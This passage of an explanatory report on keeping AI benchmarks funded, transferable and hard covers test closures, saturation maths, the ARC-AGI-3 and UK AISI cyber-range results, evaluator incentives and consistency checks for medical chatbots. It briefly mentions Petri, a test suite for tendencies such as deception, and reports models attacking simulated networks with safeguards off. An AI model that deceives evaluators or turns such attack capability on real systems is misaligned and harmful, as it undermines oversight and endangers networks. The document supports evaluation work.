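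A government budget line seems the most realistic way to fund the core staff of a test that hospitals or regulators rely on, with grants or fees paying for new questions. The evaluator should also keep enough money in reserve to close the test properly.

### Closing a test properly

Jigsaw kept Perspective running for ten months after it stopped taking new requests, which gave researchers time to archive scores. A well-run closure would leave much more behind:

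- Every version of the test and of any model that grades it, with dates. The evaluation software maintained by EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, already gives each task a version number, which contributors raise whenever a change makes old and new scores incomparable.
- The scores, together with the answers that earned them, so that others can grade the answers again.
- The code and the full test setup.
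- The rights to the questions. Another group couldn't simply take over OpenAI's share of FrontierMath if Epoch AI closed. Agreements over patient records should say in advance whether a successor may use them.
- A named successor that has agreed to take the test on and has some money to run it.

Secret questions should go privately to the successor if the test will continue. If it won't, the evaluator can usually publish them, unless they contain patient data or dangerous information.

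Dynabench shows that a company can hand over a test smoothly. Facebook's research lab launched the platform to collect examples that people find easy but AI models get wrong. In 2022 the lab transferred it to MLCommons, which formed a working group to develop it and took over a community that had contributed more than 500,000 examples. The old code page, Facebook Research's *dynabench*, sends visitors to the new one. The platform also survived a second change of management, when MLCommons moved its contests to another working group.

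Anthropic launched Petri, a set of open-source tests for tendencies such as deception, in October 2025. It later handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit, so that people would see the results as neutral. The UK AI Security Institute uses Petri, and Anthropic had used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, so Anthropic still has a reason to want it maintained. That makes the handover easier than Perspective's would be. Anthropic didn't say in its announcement who will pay for the maintenance.

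Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release Perspective's models, labelling guidelines and remaining score data. They also suggest that Jigsaw either hand the project to a group that can maintain it or help fund a successor. Releasing the material would require very little of Jigsaw, and would be easiest before the people who understand the system move on to other work.

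## Who has a reason to keep tests hard

A test can keep running through every change of funder and still become useless as models improve. Someone has to keep writing harder questions, and the people who own or pay for the test don't always gain from that.

### Why an easy test stops informing

Educational testing has a simple standard model of a test question. The chance p that a system answers correctly depends on its ability a and the question's difficulty d:

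p = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

A question gives the most information about ability when its difficulty equals the test-taker's ability, so that p, the chance of a correct answer, is one half. The information is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at that point but only 0.029 at p = 0.97, about 12% as much. A test made up of questions that easy would have to be more than eight times as long to measure ability equally well.

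Suppose one model is half a unit more able than another on this scale. On a test of 200 questions where the weaker model scores 50%, the stronger one scores 62%. That gap is about 2.5 standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. On an easier test of the same length, where the weaker model scores 97%, the stronger one scores 98.2%. The same difference in ability now produces a gap of less than one standard error, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

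Questions can also be too hard. A question that systems answer correctly 3% of the time is as uninformative as one they answer correctly 97% of the time.

Saturation matters less if the aim is to find out whether a model can do something at all. If every leading model can break into a simulated network, the network can no longer be used to rank them, but the government that built it has still learned something important about what they can do.

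### How fast tests fall

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts AI agents in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so they have to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the environments. When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, leading models scored under 1%, too low to distinguish between them.

By September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the test setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. An adapter for OpenAI's models also preserves their hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. The foundation ran Astra at several levels of reasoning effort:

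| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Scores at these effort levels differ by up to 24 points in the standard setup. With the adapter, they all fall within 1.5 points, and more effort doesn't reliably help. The same questions can therefore be informative in one setup and saturated in another. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it.

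The previous version of the test is also near the end of its usefulness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the foundation's ARC-AGI-2 contest rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has had a similar experience with its simulated company networks. In April 2026, according to AISI, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model completed half of the 32 steps on average. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a much harder network with no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, eight months after Mythos Preview's success on the small network. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it.

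These runs had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error had given the models extra starting access. The result therefore doesn't show how the models would do against a well-defended company. But Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute's head, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer".

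A saturated test can still yield some information if the evaluator records more than success or failure. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had identical success rates on Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 of model use to solve it, while GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and $168. These figures don't show how either model would perform on a harder network.

### What developers gain

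A company wants a high score to announce now, but it also wants enough room left on the test to show that its next model is better. These aims eventually conflict on any one test. OpenAI's announcement of Astra highlighted the 99.9% score, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). OpenAI has also pursued the second aim by choosing examples for HealthBench Professional that were difficult for its own models.

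Humanity's First Exam, a set of questions that people find easy, is a good test of the suspicion that companies only build exams they can win. Google DeepMind released it in November 2026, and Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that a rival's model leads with 92.4% on the exam's strictest measure. Each original question was one that at least one of five models failed at least once in four tries. Two of the models were Google's, two were Anthropic's and one was OpenAI's, which is fairer than selecting questions based on one company's failures.

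A company can have good reason to publish a hard test of something it wants to improve, but it has much less reason to publish one whose result might delay a release. Google's exam doesn't show that a company would publish a test of the second kind.

### What academics and nonprofits gain

Academics gain from creating new tests, and a test the leading models fail gets more attention than one they pass. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) write that top scores bring prestige, citations and trust, and that researchers create new benchmarks as models solve the old ones. This should produce plenty of hard tests, but some may not measure what they are supposed to. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which slightly under half offered no argument or evidence that they did.

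The ARC Prize Foundation is the clearest example of an owner that gains from making its tests harder. Its stated goal is to measure the remaining gap between AI and human-like general intelligence, so a test that models have solved is of little further use. The foundation is already on the third version of its test. But such an owner might exaggerate the importance of whatever models still can't do.

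### What paid evaluators gain

An evaluator that depends on developers for work may worry that a hard test will embarrass a client. Irregular, a commercial security firm that tests frontier models, seems at first to be a counterexample, because its FrontierCyber test leaves plenty of room for stronger models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while neither Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any at the fourth and highest level, Elite.

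However, a hard test isn't necessarily strict. A model that fails a test of a dangerous ability, such as hacking, looks safe, so a developer that wanted a reassuring result would prefer tasks too difficult for any model. A model that fails a test of medical advice looks bad, so an evaluator that feared losing clients might make its medical tests too easy and its hacking tests too hard. Irregular's easier levels guard against overly hard tests, because they show a large increase in ability that the top level alone would have missed.

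### What governments and consortia gain

Governments want to compare scores over many years, which gives them a reason to leave a test unchanged. The UK institute has avoided this problem so far by keeping its old, small network alongside the new ones. It still uses the old network to compare models over time, including open-weight models that lag behind the leaders, while Zero Energy was meant to challenge the strongest models. Running both costs more than running a single test, and a government institute whose budget shrank might have to choose between the old test and the new ones.

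The members of a consortium help to decide what is on their own exam. Esposito and Zhang extend their model of benchmarks to cover this. Each question has a weight in the final score, and a company can spend effort on raising the weight of questions that suit it:

new weight = original weight + λ × effort × advantage

Here λ measures how open the test's design is to influence. The company has more reason to try to influence it as λ rises and as more depends on the score. Suppose a chatbot scores 90% on writing notes and 60% on checking doses, and each counts for half the total. Its total is 75%. If its developer persuades the test's owner to count writing notes for 70%, the total rises to 81%, though the questions are no easier. Esposito and Zhang think companies more often influence a test by selecting its questions or removing unfavourable ones than by changing the weights.

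Rival members are likely to resist each other's attempts to bias a test. But rivalry gives them no reason to keep a category in which they all do badly, and the main danger for a safety test like AILuminate is that they will drop one.

MLCommons' speed tests suggest that a consortium can keep a test demanding when its members profit from the difficulty. In 2025 MLCommons replaced the GPT-3 task in its training benchmark with one based on a Meta model more than twice as large. Companies that sell computers for AI want to show them handling the largest models. Companies that sell chatbots have no comparable sales reason to support a safety test that every chatbot fails.

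### Who can write and grade harder questions

An owner with good reason to make a test harder may still not find people who can do it. Esposito and Zhang argue that the hardest questions need a writer with professional expertise, knowledge of how AI fails and skill in designing tests. An eminent cardiologist who has rarely used a chatbot may write questions that it can answer easily. Esposito and Zhang believe ten thousand less expert writers can't replace a hundred very good ones, because most of the questions they wrote would no longer distinguish the leading models from one another.

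Pay data from micro1 are consistent with this. Professionals whose tasks and credentials put them in the top quarter for difficulty and scarcity earned 35 to 50% more per hour than in their main jobs, while those doing routine tasks earned almost no premium. In medicine, the premium was concentrated in unusual cases and cases that required combining several kinds of evidence.

Grading is difficult too, since the experts who set a question may get the answer wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level academic questions, and found that the official answers to 16 were incorrect or physically impossible. The researchers picked questions that need several steps of reasoning, so the error rate for the whole exam may differ. A model that answered all 99 correctly would score only about 84%. Such errors matter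 little when models score 20%, but they can decide the ranking when scores are near the top of the scale.

But not every hard question needs an elite expert. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six models on 85 visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. Alongside its exam, Google also launched a three-week public contest with $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026).

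Experts can misjudge what a model will find difficult. On Irregular's test, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the challenges labelled easy and 17% of those labelled hard. A test's owner should therefore try questions on several models before relying on experts' difficulty labels.

Tests like ARC-AGI-3 and Zero Energy reduce the need for expert graders, because software can check whether an agent has reached its goal. The money goes into building the environment instead. This approach can work in medicine for tasks such as ordering the right test in a simulated record system, but clinicians still have to judge whether advice to a frightened patient was good. The shortage of experts is probably most serious for that kind of judgment.

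### A rule in place of goodwill

Car safety testing shows how a rule can keep tests hard when an owner's goodwill might not. Euro NCAP has published crash-test ratings of new cars in Europe since 1997. Its members include governments, motoring clubs, consumer groups and insurers' research bodies. Manufacturers can pay to have their own cars tested, but they aren't members and don't set the standard.

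Carmakers attacked Euro NCAP's first tests as so severe that no car could earn four stars, then the top rating. A Volvo earned four stars within months. Since then Euro NCAP has repeatedly raised the requirements, publishing the changes in advance so that manufacturers can design for them. It now plans to update them every three years. In 2005 the Fiat Punto earned five stars for protecting adult passengers. Euro NCAP tested the model again in 2017, when it was still on sale, and gave it no stars, mainly because it was an old design without the safety technology that newer cars had. Each rating carries a year, so buyers can see which standard applied.

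An owner that has promised to raise the standard on a known date doesn't have to decide each time whether to upset the companies it tests. Euro NCAP can also be demanding because the law sets a separate minimum for selling a car. If its five-star standard were the legal minimum, every increase would take cars off the market, and manufacturers would fight it much harder. AI evaluators should also have both a stable pass mark for safety and a separate comparative test that gets harder.

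Three years would be far too long for AI, so the rule would have to depend on scores. For example, an owner could promise to start work on a new version when the best models from three developers pass 70%, and to release it when they pass 90%. The rule would need to name the test setup, because Astra had passed both marks on ARC-AGI-3 by September with the adapter, while even GPT-6.2 Astra had barely passed the first on the standard setup. Since Zero Energy took five months to build, the owner of a similar test might have to begin the next version before releasing the current one.

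Such a rule can also preserve comparisons over time. Exam boards often include some old questions in a new paper so they can work out how much harder or easier it is than earlier ones. An AI evaluator can do the same, or run a few older models on both the old and new versions of a test. A funder could write these requirements into a grant, a contract or the terms of a pooled fee, so that the test's upkeep doesn't depend on the owner's enthusiasm.

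### How hard is too hard

A test of medical AI can become a worse guide for hospitals as it gets harder. Suppose that 95% of a clinic's patients are routine cases and 5% are difficult. Model A handles 99% of the routine cases and 60% of the difficult ones correctly, and model B handles 97% and 80%. A test made only of difficult cases would favour B by 20 points. But among 10,000 of the clinic's patients, A would make 295 mistakes (95 on routine cases and 200 on difficult ones), and B would make 385 (285 and 100).

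B might still be the better choice if mistakes in difficult cases do more harm. A hospital can't judge that from a single score on hard questions. It needs separate results for a sample that resembles its ordinary patients and for difficult cases.

Models will reach near-perfect scores on the sample of ordinary patients first. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) suggests that evaluators can keep learning from easy questions by requiring consistent answers. Its 544 questions come in families of four close variants, and evaluators ask each question repeatedly. The best five of the 18 models tested answered 96 to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%) when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. Across all 18 models, the gap between the share of families a model sometimes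 solved and the share it always solved ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

The exam is general, and visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the figures can't be applied to medical advice. Google also chose questions that at least one model had already failed, so the results don't show an ordinary error rate. But consistency matters a great deal in medicine. If a chatbot answers a simple question about paracetamol correctly 98% of the time and 10,000 people ask it, about 200 of them get a wrong answer.

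A hospital could apply the same method to its own work fairly cheaply. Physicians would choose 50 questions that patients often ask and write three variants of each. The hospital would then ask the chatbot every version several times and count how many of the 50 it answered correctly every time.
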